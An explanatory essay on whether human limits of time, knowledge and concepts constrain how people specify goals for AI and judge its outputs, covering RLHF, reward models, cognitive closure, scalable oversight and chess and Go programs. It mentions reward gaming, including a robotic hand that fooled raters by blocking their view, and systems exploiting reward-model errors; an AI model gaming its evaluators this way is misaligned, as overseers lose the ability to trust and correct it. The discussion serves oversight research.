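# Whether the limits of human cognition constrain how well people can specify goals and judge AI outputs

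## What people do for AI systems, and the argument that their limits carry over

An AI system such as a chatbot is a very large mathematical function, and training sets the numbers inside it. Chatbots are first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. After pretraining, the system holds a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives the example of a user who types "What is the capital of France?" and gets back similar questions about Germany and Italy.

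People do two jobs to make such a system useful. They specify goals, using instructions, examples, a reward function or a formal statement to say what the system should achieve. They also judge outputs, using any means available to decide whether an answer or action is correct or good. The judge is the person whose verdict counts, plus any tools they use.

Specifying goals and judging outputs both depend on what people can conceive, understand and check. Some researchers conclude that AI trained by people cannot become much more capable than people. Others expect that it will, and worry that nobody will then be able to tell its good work from its bad work.

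### Specifying a goal

The simplest way to specify a goal is to write it down. Users do this for a single task with every request, and AI companies do it for all tasks at once, in long documents about how their systems should behave. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, published a new "constitution" for Claude in January 2026 and calls it a crucial part of training. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the text to produce artificial training data and to rank responses. OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command made up of that document and the instructions of OpenAI, developers and users. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe the Model Spec as a living document, which grows as the company finds new cases that it has to cover.

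People also specify goals by example. In instruction tuning, which usually follows pretraining, the system learns to imitate good answers to sample requests. Around 2022, about ten thousand examples were enough, and people wrote most of them. For Tülu 3, an openly documented 2024 system that Lambert helped build, the developers used about a million examples, most of them from other AI models.

A reward function requires more precision. It is a formula that scores whatever the system does, and reinforcement learning trains the system to raise that score. For many tasks, nobody knows what formula to write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation will often lead to behaviour that scores well but isn't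 what anyone wanted. Such an approximation is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the goal.

### From ratings to a reward model

Christiano and colleagues used human judgments in place of the missing formula, since a person may recognise a behaviour they can't define or demonstrate. In one experiment, a rater watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot and picked the better attempt at a backflip in each pair. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

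This became reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a system to produce outputs that people rate highly. The standard method for chatbots comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who began by writing good answers to sample requests. The developers then tuned GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.

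Then, for each of some 33,000 requests, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the system's answers, which gives between six and 36 pairwise comparisons per request. The developers used these comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that takes a request and an answer and returns a single score. In the last step, which did not involve the contractors, the system answered another 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The developers also subtracted a penalty that grew as the system drifted from the version that had imitated the contractors, because a system optimized too hard for the score starts to exploit the reward model's errors.

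A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 connects the rankings to the scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the reward model assumes that a judge prefers A with probability

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

When the scores are equal, the judge has an even chance of picking A. If A scores one point higher, the judge picks it about 73 percent of the time, and if it scores three points higher, about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible.

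The score therefore predicts approval, which is itself a proxy for quality. The contractors were not the users who wrote the requests, so they had to infer from the text what each user wanted, and any two of them agreed on about 73 percent of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits the system to the stated preferences of one group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to "human values" in some broader sense. The procedure still worked well, and the contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

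### Rewards from what happens

A grounded reward is a training signal based on outcomes rather than a person's opinion of the output, such as whether the system wins a game, its program passes the tests, or its answer to a mathematics problem matches the known solution. For language models, this method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a term that Lambert traces to the work on Tülu 3. The Chinese model DeepSeek R1 made it popular. By Lambert's figures, R1's developers used about 147,000 hours of processor time on reinforcement learning, some 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used on pretraining. He reports that this share has since been growing in leading systems.

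People remain involved in training indirectly, even when nobody looks at each new answer. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) survey training methods that need less and less human supervision, and they point out that even these may rest on reference answers, rules or environments that people made. Human intent also enters through objectives, starting data and safety constraints. Creative writing, open-ended questions and many long tasks have no automatic test, so developers use reward models or AI judges, whose scores Yang and colleagues again treat as proxies. A current chatbot has usually gone through instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and training on verifiable rewards.

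### The argument in steps

The argument that human limits carry over has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Human concepts, knowledge and attention are limited.
2. People can specify only goals that they can conceive.
3. People can judge only what they can understand or check.
4. AI systems get their shape from the goals that people specify and the outputs that people judge.
5. So the limits of people carry over, either to the systems or to people's supervision of them.

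The limits in premise 1 are of different kinds. A rater may be in a hurry, may never have studied the subject, or may lack a concept that the answer depends on. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as tractable, meaning that developers could reduce them without abandoning RLHF. They class people's difficulty evaluating hard tasks as fundamental because, in their view, it persists even when the judge has perfect information and extended time.

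The words "or check" in premise 3 matter because a person can test a program without understanding how it works. Premise 2 is about what people can ask for, so it would apply even if every answer were easy to check. Premise 4 covers grounded rewards only if it is read broadly, so that choosing the game or writing the tests counts as specifying the goal.

### A ceiling or a gap

The "either ... or" in the conclusion joins two claims that people often confuse. The first, the capability ceiling, is that a system trained on human judgement cannot become much better than that judgement, so it stops improving. The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton argued for such a ceiling in 2025. The second, the oversight gap, is that a system's outputs go beyond what its judges can reliably evaluate, so people cannot tell that it is still improving.

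A rater compares two answers to the same question. Answer A is right, and answer B is equally good except for an error that the rater cannot see. In the set-up that Christiano and colleagues used, the rater could call the pair equal, in which case the label counted half for each side, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair was dropped from the data. Either way, the data do not show that A is right. An even split pushes the two scores together in training, because the training error on the pair is 0.69 when A and B score the same and 0.81 when either leads by a point. A rater who had to choose would be guessing, and over many such pairs the guesses would average out to the same even split.

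Suppose that before RLHF the system gave answers like A to 60 out of 100 such questions, and answers like B to the rest. If both kinds of answer get the same score, only the penalty for drift affects training, and that penalty is smallest when the system doesn't change. The system therefore continues to be right 60 times out of 100. This is a small example of the capability ceiling, since the system does not learn the distinction from a judge who cannot draw it.

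*CogEvol* (2026) reports a similar case in which the judge was an AI system. Its developers were preparing to train a model that generates pages of learning material. Under their first instructions, the judge gave 91 percent of one model's pages the top mark for scientific correctness. They observe that such a reward "gives the policy nothing to learn from" (the policy is the model in training), so they rewrote the judge's instructions to spread out the marks.

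To illustrate the oversight gap, suppose instead that the system improves by another route, such as grounded rewards on problems with known solutions, and now gets 90 of the 100 questions right. The rater still cannot tell A from B and cannot notice the change. The rater would also miss a fall to 30. The figures in the table, like those above, are invented.

| | Right answers, according to an answer key | The rater's verdict on A and B |
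|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 60 in 100 | Equally good |
| Afterwards, with a capability ceiling | 60 in 100 | Equally good |
| Afterwards, with an oversight gap | 90 in 100, or 30 in 100 | Equally good |

The right-hand column is the same in every row, so nobody can tell from the rater's verdicts whether there is a ceiling or a gap. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as an answer key, an experiment or a better-informed judge. The same system might also have a ceiling in one subject and a gap in another, for example if its developers trained it on ratings for essays and on test results for code.

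The limits of human judgment can cause training to fail in practice. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used flat images to rate a robotic hand that was learning to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object instead of towards the object, because the raters could not tell the difference.

In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Jan Leike (2023), one of the leaders of the team behind InstructGPT, described the oversight gap with a graph of task difficulty against AI progress. AI systems can take on harder tasks as they progress, but the difficulty of the tasks that humans can reliably evaluate "doesn't scale with AI progress". He expected RLHF to start failing around the point where tasks become too hard for people to evaluate. His example was a language model that writes an entire code base, which might contain many subtle bugs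 that human reviewers would miss. He did not have this worry about chess, because a person can see who won without understanding the strategy.

In response, Leike wanted to build scalable oversight: methods, usually involving AI help, that let people supervise work they could not evaluate unaided. Examples include debate between AI systems and breaking a hard judgement into easier ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the problem. In one from 2016, the amount of human oversight is limited, while in one from 2022, the systems may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. If the methods work, they affect the ceiling as well as the gap, because a judge who can tell A from B with help can also train a system to prefer A. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that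 developers could therefore use them to build capabilities beyond what humans can reliably monitor.

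## Limits of time, knowledge and concepts

Suppose a reviewer approves a program with a serious error. The reviewer may have had ten minutes for a job that needed a day. Or the error may be in the encryption, which the reviewer has never studied but could learn in a year or two. It is also conceivable that recognising the error takes a concept that no human can form. Premise 1 of the argument (that human concepts, knowledge and attention are limited) covers all three cases. But more time would solve the first problem and study would solve the second, while neither would solve the third.

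Nobody disputes the limits of time and attention, and researchers have measured how often they cause judges to miss errors. Missing knowledge takes longer to fix, and learning gives a person intuition as well as facts. In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) describe this in quantum mechanics. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully, even to get trivial results. Experts often know roughly what result to expect before doing the full calculation, and can feel that a conclusion is wrong before they can explain why. A judge with that training catches errors that a beginner would miss.

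But nobody can train in everything, so people lack knowledge partly because they lack time. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle that took a very large accelerator and thousands of collaborators to find, but they say the scientific community as a whole does.

Limits on concepts are harder to demonstrate, because anyone who could describe a missing concept in full would already have it. Philosophers have therefore argued for such limits indirectly, from the structure of the mind, from comparisons with animals and children, and from problems that no one has yet solved.

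### Cognitive closure

The usual term for a limit on concepts is cognitive closure, from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*, McGinn (1989) defines a type of mind as "cognitively closed" to a property or theory exactly when its "concept-forming procedures" cannot extend to "a grasp of" the property or "an understanding of" the theory.

McGinn explains closure by comparing species. Monkeys can grasp things that rats cannot, and people can grasp things that monkeys cannot. Monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of an electron, but electrons still exist, so closure is a fact about the mind, not the thing. McGinn also imagines a creature that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived. It could never think of atoms, so it could never explain the objects around it in terms of atoms, but their behaviour might still puzzle it. A judge in that position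 could ask a good question but be unable to follow any correct answer.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called a similar idea epistemic boundedness. A mind is bounded if its organisation puts "epistemically significant constraints" on what it can believe. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, takes this to mean constraints that block some true and non-trivial beliefs. Fodor argued that anything able to learn must have some built-in structure, since a brick has none and learns nothing. He could not see how a mind could have such structure without limits on what it can believe.

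The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. Before the discovery of the structure of DNA, the mechanism of heredity was an unsolved problem, not a mystery. Chomsky attributes science to an inborn "science forming faculty", which he expects to be limited in scope, as other biological systems are. He doesn't think that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries, so a mystery may look just like a hard problem to the people working on it.

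These claims are about what is possible in principle, so they are stronger than they may sound. In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) set out three conditions for closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind, which excludes regions of the universe too distant to observe. Second, it must hold in principle, which excludes a mere lack of time, interest or resources. Third, it must be complete, so that people could not produce the true theory at all. When a rater is tired or never took the relevant course, the obstacle meets only the first condition.

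McGinn thought consciousness was a real case. He assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how brains produce experience, and argued that human beings cannot form a concept of it. Introspection, for example, shows people their experiences but not how those experiences depend on the brain. He admitted that the long record of failure is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive", and put more weight on how deeply the problem baffles people.

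Vlerick and Boudry object that bafflement is evidence about whether a theory will ever make intuitive sense to people, rather than whether people can find a true theory. Quantum mechanics makes very accurate predictions, though even physicists struggle to imagine a particle in two places at once. A person can also perfectly grasp a false theory, such as Ptolemy's astronomy, which puts the earth at the centre. Vlerick and Boudry call the inability to grasp a theory "psychological closure", and they argue that McGinn has shown this at most.

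Their objection defeats McGinn's inference, but they concede it does not show that human minds are open to everything. As premise 3 allows, a person might confirm an AI system's theory by testing its predictions, even if the theory never made sense to anyone. But the example of Ptolemy means that a judge's feeling of having understood an AI's answer is poor evidence that the answer is true.

### Permanent nine-year-olds and a child at the chessboard

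In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argued against the thesis that whatever exists must be something people could conceive. Edward (2009), in *Nagel on Conceivability*, explains that "could" here includes what people might learn to conceive, as someone who has never seen snow might learn to think about it. Nagel compared us to people with a permanent mental age of nine, who will never conceive some things that other adults can. Similarly, there might be beings as far above ordinary adults as ordinary adults are above these people, and they might conceive things that we never could.

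The analogy makes closure easy to imagine, but it does not show that such beings or such truths exist. Nagel only needed them to be possible, and Edward thinks the analogy fails to support even that. Nagel's opponents already knew that their view went against common sense, and they believed they had compelling reasons for it. Edward compares Nagel to someone who argues against determinism by explaining why people find free will intuitive.

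Nagel's main example of an opponent was Donald Davidson, whose 1974 essay "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" asked what could justify believing that some creatures have a set of concepts entirely different from ours. He argued that to credit them with concepts, we would need evidence that their sounds or marks are a language. The evidence would be that we can interpret them, which means assigning meanings to the sounds or marks so that the creatures turn out to have mostly true and sensible beliefs. If every attempt at interpretation had to fail, we would have no reason to call them a language. Davidson concluded that we cannot make sense of the idea of a conceptual scheme we could never interpret.

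Davidson's argument is a good one against wholly alien minds, but AI systems are not wholly alien. People can interpret most of what a chatbot writes, and might use that to locate the part they can't follow. For partial failures of interpretation, Davidson claims only that nobody could clearly separate a difference in concepts from a difference in beliefs. There can also be evidence of ability without interpretation. When a chess program beats every human player, something in it must track which positions are good, whether or not anyone can put that into words. A follower of Davidson might answer that winning shows skill and not concepts, but that answer would not help the people who have to judge the program's moves.

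Edward has a different reason to think Davidson's view leaves room for human limits. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a game in which one player resigns, and asks why. The players explain that the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves and go through it on the board, but the child can't follow. The child can follow such explanations only in fairly simple positions and will never manage this one, yet has every concept the explanation uses, such as king, move and checkmate.

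So even if people could state every truth in their own language, there might be some they could not understand. *Thomas Nagel’s view that Davidson is an idealist* concludes that Davidson can accept that the world has features humans cannot conceive of. The example also shows that a judge can fall short even without lacking time, knowledge or concepts. The child has been shown the moves, knows the rules and has the concepts, but still can't hold the whole combination in mind at once. Someone reviewing a very long program or proof seems more likely to have this problem than to lack a concept.

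The chess child is a thought experiment, however, and Edward stipulates that the child will never understand. A real child could write down each possible reply and work through them one at a time. The main disagreement between the pessimists and their critics is whether such aids remove the limit or only raise it.

### What tools and other people add

Vlerick accepts that the structure of the mind limits how people can represent the world, but he denies that there must therefore be parts of the world they cannot represent. One creature might locate a point in space by two coordinates, and another by a square within a square within a square. Even if neither can use the other's method, both can locate the same point as precisely as they like. Similarly, a bat finds a fly by echo and a frog finds one by sight. An AI system could represent a chemical reaction in a way that nobody can follow,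 and a chemist might still be able to describe the same reaction in other terms.

Vlerick also complains that the pessimists consider only the unaided mind. McGinn once compared hopeless intellectual projects to human flight, and Vlerick points out that people do fly, in aeroplanes. With pencil and paper, a ten-year-old reasonably good at mathematics can solve problems that nobody could solve in their head. Tools can change how people think as well as how much they can process. Kant held that people could think of space and time only as absolute and independent of each other, but Einstein used mathematics to replace that picture.

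Boudry and colleagues make the same point with a story about alien anthropologists who visit Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors observe that human brains evolved among medium-sized objects at low speeds, and they conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time. Human biology has hardly changed since then, but people have developed the theory by inventing mathematics and instruments and by pooling what they knew.

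These examples show that closure does not follow from having a limited brain. They are weaker evidence that tools will let people find every truth, because the history of science records only the truths that people found. Vlerick grants that closure remains possible. Boudry and colleagues want anyone who declares a problem a mystery to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would bring people any closer to a solution. Probably nobody could ever show that, but the lack of such a proof would not establish that there is no limit.

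Relying on a tool also raises a problem of trust. Vlerick mentions a colour-blind man who learns which objects are red by asking his wife, and a scientist who identifies acids with litmus paper, which turns red in acid. Both can sort things correctly without sensing the property themselves. Chemists can trust litmus paper because they have other ways to confirm that a liquid is acidic. A judge who uses an AI system to find out whether AI systems are right about something needs a similar independent check, because otherwise the judge is only repeating the system's answer.

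Other people are the most important aid to understanding discussed in this literature. Boudry and colleagues describe how a group can understand something that no member could understand alone. Each specialist has to trust the others, and someone still has to decide whether the parts fit together. Members of a physics collaboration can question one another and have had years to learn whose work is reliable, while a rater with an hour to judge one long answer has much less evidence of whether it is reliable.

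Boudry and colleagues expect that if human understanding has a limit, reaching it will be more like sinking into a swamp than hitting a wall. Each advance will take more effort than the one before, but progress will never become impossible. They allow that some theories may eventually be beyond everyone's intuitive grasp. This picture is fairly hopeful for science because scientists can wait, but people supervising AI systems often can't. If people need ten years to understand a result and an AI system produces a new one every day, most of the results will go unjudged, even though no single result is beyond human understanding.

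### Universal explainers and a calculation by hand

The physicist David Deutsch rejects cognitive closure. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he claims that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that any other being can. His model is the universal computer. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can run any program that any other computer can, and a person with enough paper can carry out the same steps. According to Deutsch, other minds could therefore surpass ours only in speed or memory, and people can get both from machines.

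If he is right, McGinn's comparison with rats and monkeys and Nagel's with nine-year-olds are much weaker, because there would be no higher level of cognition above the human one. Boudry and colleagues suggest a more cautious version as a possibility worth considering. Other animals might resemble adding machines, with rigid limits, while human thought, with its open-ended set of tools, might resemble a universal computer.

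The appeal to universality can be tested on a language model. To produce a token, which is a short word or a piece of one, a typical model does about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, a multiplication and an addition. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations per token. A person doing one operation per second, without sleeping, would need about 6,300 years to produce one token and more than three million years to produce an answer of 500 tokens.

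Even with enough time to do a model's calculations by hand, people would not understand its answer. If eight billion people shared the work, each would have 25 operations to do per token, which would take less than half a minute, plus the time needed to pass numbers to one another. Together they would produce the same words as the model, but none of them would know why the answer came out as it did or whether it was true. The group would not understand it collectively either, as physicists understand the Higgs boson. A physicist can explain a detector to a colleague, but someone who shared the product of two numbers from the middle of the calculation would explain nothing.

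So a person could carry out every step of a calculation without understanding what it achieves. Deutsch could agree, because he regards explaining as more than computing. He would say that people should look for a better explanation, one that covers what the model's numbers stand for and why the method works. Such explanations sometimes exist, and researchers have taught grandmasters a few of the concepts that a chess program uses. But the universality of computers does not guarantee that every output has an explanation short enough for a person to take in. For some outputs, the shortest complete explanation might be almost as long as the calculation.

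The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowing whether and why its result holds. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, which have far too many steps for anyone to follow, but the definition fits language models equally well. Someone who did a model's calculation by hand would see every number and could check the arithmetic, but would still know almost nothing relevant to whether the model's answer was correct.

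Essential opacity is a weaker condition than cognitive closure. A process can be essentially opaque to humans just because it has more steps than anyone could work through in a lifetime, even if each step is simple and uses only familiar concepts. Vlerick and Boudry would not count that as closure. People can still judge the outputs of some opaque processes. Someone who can't follow a weather simulation, for example, can compare its forecast with the next day's weather. Opacity matters more when nobody can observe the outcome, or when the outcome comes too late to be useful.

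### Cost or capacity

Researchers who work on scalable oversight disagree about which of these limits matters most in practice. Some think it is mainly time. They expect AI systems to take so many actions that people could not investigate them all, even though people could understand any one of them if they investigated for long enough. As a hypothetical example, if a system took 10,000 actions in a day and each needed an hour of review, one day's output would occupy a reviewer for about five working years. The purpose of scalable oversight would then be to get equally good judgements with far fewer human hours.

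Their standard example is an AI system that has to fix a bug in a large program. It reads the existing code, writes new code, runs some tests and submits the change. A reviewer then has to decide how good the change is and whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. The reviewer can study the relevant code, the tests and the record of everything the system did, and does not need to know the best possible fix.

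A critic may ask what it means to understand a single action. When an AI system solving a maze turns left, there seems to be nothing to understand about the turn apart from the plan for the whole route. Defenders of the cost view reply that people can divide most work into steps with definite aims and ask how well each step serves its aim. For a maze, they would check only where the system ends up and how long it took, because nobody cares about the individual turns, which are unlikely to do any damage.

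On the capacity view, some outputs would defeat human judges however much time they had. Casper and colleagues come close to this view, since they do not expect extra time to resolve people's difficulty with hard tasks. Edward's example of the chess child is a reason to take the view seriously, because the child understands each move but spending more time on the explanation does not help. Being able to understand any single step therefore does not imply being able to understand the whole. The cost view must also assume that people, or people with tools, can combine their judgements of the steps into a reliable judgement of the result. In the bug example, two changes might each be harmless alone but open a security hole together.

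The capacity view requires only that some tasks have parts that depend on one another in more ways than a judge can keep track of. Such tasks could exist even if humans can form every concept, so researchers can find out whether they are common without settling the question of cognitive closure. An experimenter could give judges ten times as long on tasks with known answers. If their accuracy kept rising, cost would be the main obstacle. If it levelled off while many errors remained, the judges would need more knowledge, better tools or a different way of dividing the work, because more hours of the same review would help little.

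## Whether people can learn the concepts an AI system uses

Limits on human concepts matter less if people can learn new concepts from the systems they judge. No teaching could overcome cognitive closure, but people might be able to learn a merely unfamiliar concept from examples or an explanation. Go and chess are good tests of this because programs now beat every human player at both, and nobody disputes who won a game.

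### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from Google DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone diagonally next to a stone of Lee's that was on the fourth line from the edge. Players rarely tried this move, called a shoulder hit, so far from the edge because it lets the opponent take territory along the side. AlphaGo estimated the chance that a human would play the move at 1 in 10,000, according to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*.

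Of the two English-language commentators, one called the move very strange and the other thought it was a mistake. One of them, Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, first assumed that someone had relayed the move wrongly, according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a viewer's account. In *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a forum thread from the time, one contributor reported reading that Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laughed at what was probably this move. Lee took nearly 15 minutes to respond to the move.

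Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost 5–0 to AlphaGo the previous October, was puzzled by the move at first but found it beautiful after studying it. Others judged it mainly by the rest of the game. AlphaGo won, and the forum contributors noted that neither Lee nor the commentators had found any real errors in Lee's play. If Lee had not played badly, AlphaGo must have played better than it seemed to. The Future of Life Institute quotes Lee as saying that he never felt he was leading and that AlphaGo "had played a near perfect game".

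The result persuaded people that the move was good, but it did not explain why. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, write that the general concept behind the move "is yet to be understood". A win is also weak evidence that any one move was good, because players can win despite a mistake. In game five, according to Google's *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* (2016), one of AlphaGo's early moves seemed to be an error but might equally have been a good new idea. AlphaGo won that game too, and took the match 4–1. After move 37, experts had good reason not to dismiss AlphaGo's strange moves, but they still could not reliably tell which ones were errors.

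### Finding concepts in AlphaZero

DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts could still be read from the numbers inside its network. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess network that plays at grandmaster level. Human concepts such as control of the centre could be read from its early layers with up to 85 percent accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50 to 65 percent. Strong programs therefore seem to share many concepts with people and to use others too. The low accuracy in the deeper layers does not show what those other concepts are, or whether people could learn them.

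In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to find some of these concepts and teach them to grandmasters. They defined a concept as "a unit of knowledge", meaning information that helps with a task and includes nothing irrelevant.

AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into layers of numbers called activations. The researchers represented a concept as a list of weights, v, with one weight for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation in the layer's list, z, by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in the position. This method can miss concepts that the network encodes in a more complicated way.

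To find the weights, they used the search that AlphaZero runs before each move, in which it explores many continuations and picks the best. They compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had explored, and looked for weights that satisfied

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) and z⁻(t) are the activations at step t of the chosen continuation and of a worse one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also minimized the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero and removes irrelevant information. The method doesn't need labeled positions, so it can find concepts that have no name.

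Schut and colleagues looked for things AlphaZero had learned late in training by focusing on positions where two versions of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move. They also checked whether AlphaZero's games contained anything that human games did not. They ran 17,184 positions from each set of games through the network and counted the independent directions in which the activations varied. In one late layer, they found 8,269 directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, which suggests, but does not prove, that AlphaZero's play involves extra concepts.

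### What the filters removed

Many of the candidates were not worth teaching because they matched known concepts or applied to only one position, so the researchers put all the candidates through two filters.

The first was teachability, which they tested by using an earlier version of AlphaZero as a student. The student agreed with the final version on fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. It learned the concept faster from the concept's own positions. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the candidates.

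The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to reconstruct each list of weights from the activations in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters. A concept that passes the second filter is new relative to how people have played, though some player may have thought of it without using it.

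These percentages do not measure how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people cannot learn. Some rejected candidates were probably noise or familiar ideas. Others may have been real concepts that the student program failed to learn, and the researchers did not try those on people. Because they tested people only on concepts the student program could learn, their results can show that people can learn some machine concepts, but not what share.

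### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each round. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no explanations, and nobody told them which concept a puzzle illustrated. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

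| Grandmaster | Correct before seeing AlphaZero's solutions | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 correct (25 percent) to 24 of 51 (47 percent). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, a measure of how far chance might have moved that average. But if each concept counts as one observation, changes in that pattern with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain was probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

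The cause of the gain is also uncertain. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round and AlphaZero's solutions may have prompted the players to look for odd, complicated moves in general. The student programs had a comparison group that trained on random positions, but the grandmasters did not. A group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions would have helped to separate this effect from learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

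In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster made a natural developing move, bishop to e3. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5 instead, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3 anyway. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better game. Without the pawn's advance, White would be losing. Provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but grandmasters would rarely consider a queen sacrifice for a long-term advantage. The player who studied the concept behind this puzzle solved none of the four puzzles in the first round and two of four in the last.

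The researchers admit that it may not be clear what this puzzle has in common with another that illustrates the same concept. So the grandmaster may have learned to apply an idea that nobody in the study could define. That might be enough for judging outputs, since a player who can find such a move can probably recognise it when a program plays it. Knowledge they can't define is less useful for specifying goals in writing or for teaching the idea to other judges.

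Who is being taught also matters. Schut and colleagues picked world champions because AlphaZero's concepts were more likely to be only slightly beyond what they already knew. A club player would have much more to learn, and most people who rate AI outputs are not the world's leading experts on what they rate.

### Human Go after AlphaGo

Go offers evidence from many more players. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate the chance of winning after each human move and after the move the program would have made, and counted a smaller difference as a better decision. They found that after superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more moves that nobody had made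 before, and that the rise in novelty was associated with the rise in quality.

*Computers and chess masters*, a review of research on chess and Go, reports that the quality of Go moves was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on the new methods came out. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. The review also describes a natural experiment in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes it much more likely that the programs caused the improvement.

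But players can improve by copying moves that they do not understand. *Hybrid social learning* describes a steep increase since 2017 in how often human moves match those of a program like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, and suggests that people copy the program's solutions and keep using them. Even a move that appears in no earlier record of human games may be copied from a program. Copying helps only while the game follows a line the player has memorised, whereas a concept also helps in positions the player has never seen. The chess study tested its four players on unseen positions, so although it is small, it is better evidence than the Go findings that people can learn concepts.

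Even after this improvement, people remain far behind AI at Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* compares Elo ratings, which predict how often one player will beat another. No human has passed 3,900, and AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. By the standard Elo formula, a player 1,285 points behind would win about one game in 1,600.

Human players may also pick up a program's errors. In 2017, Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked Go player, lost 3–0 to AlphaGo's Master version. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* quotes his conclusion that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. Anyone who had learned to play like Master would have learned its weaknesses too, and would have discovered those weaknesses only because a stronger program came along.

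### New words for machine concepts

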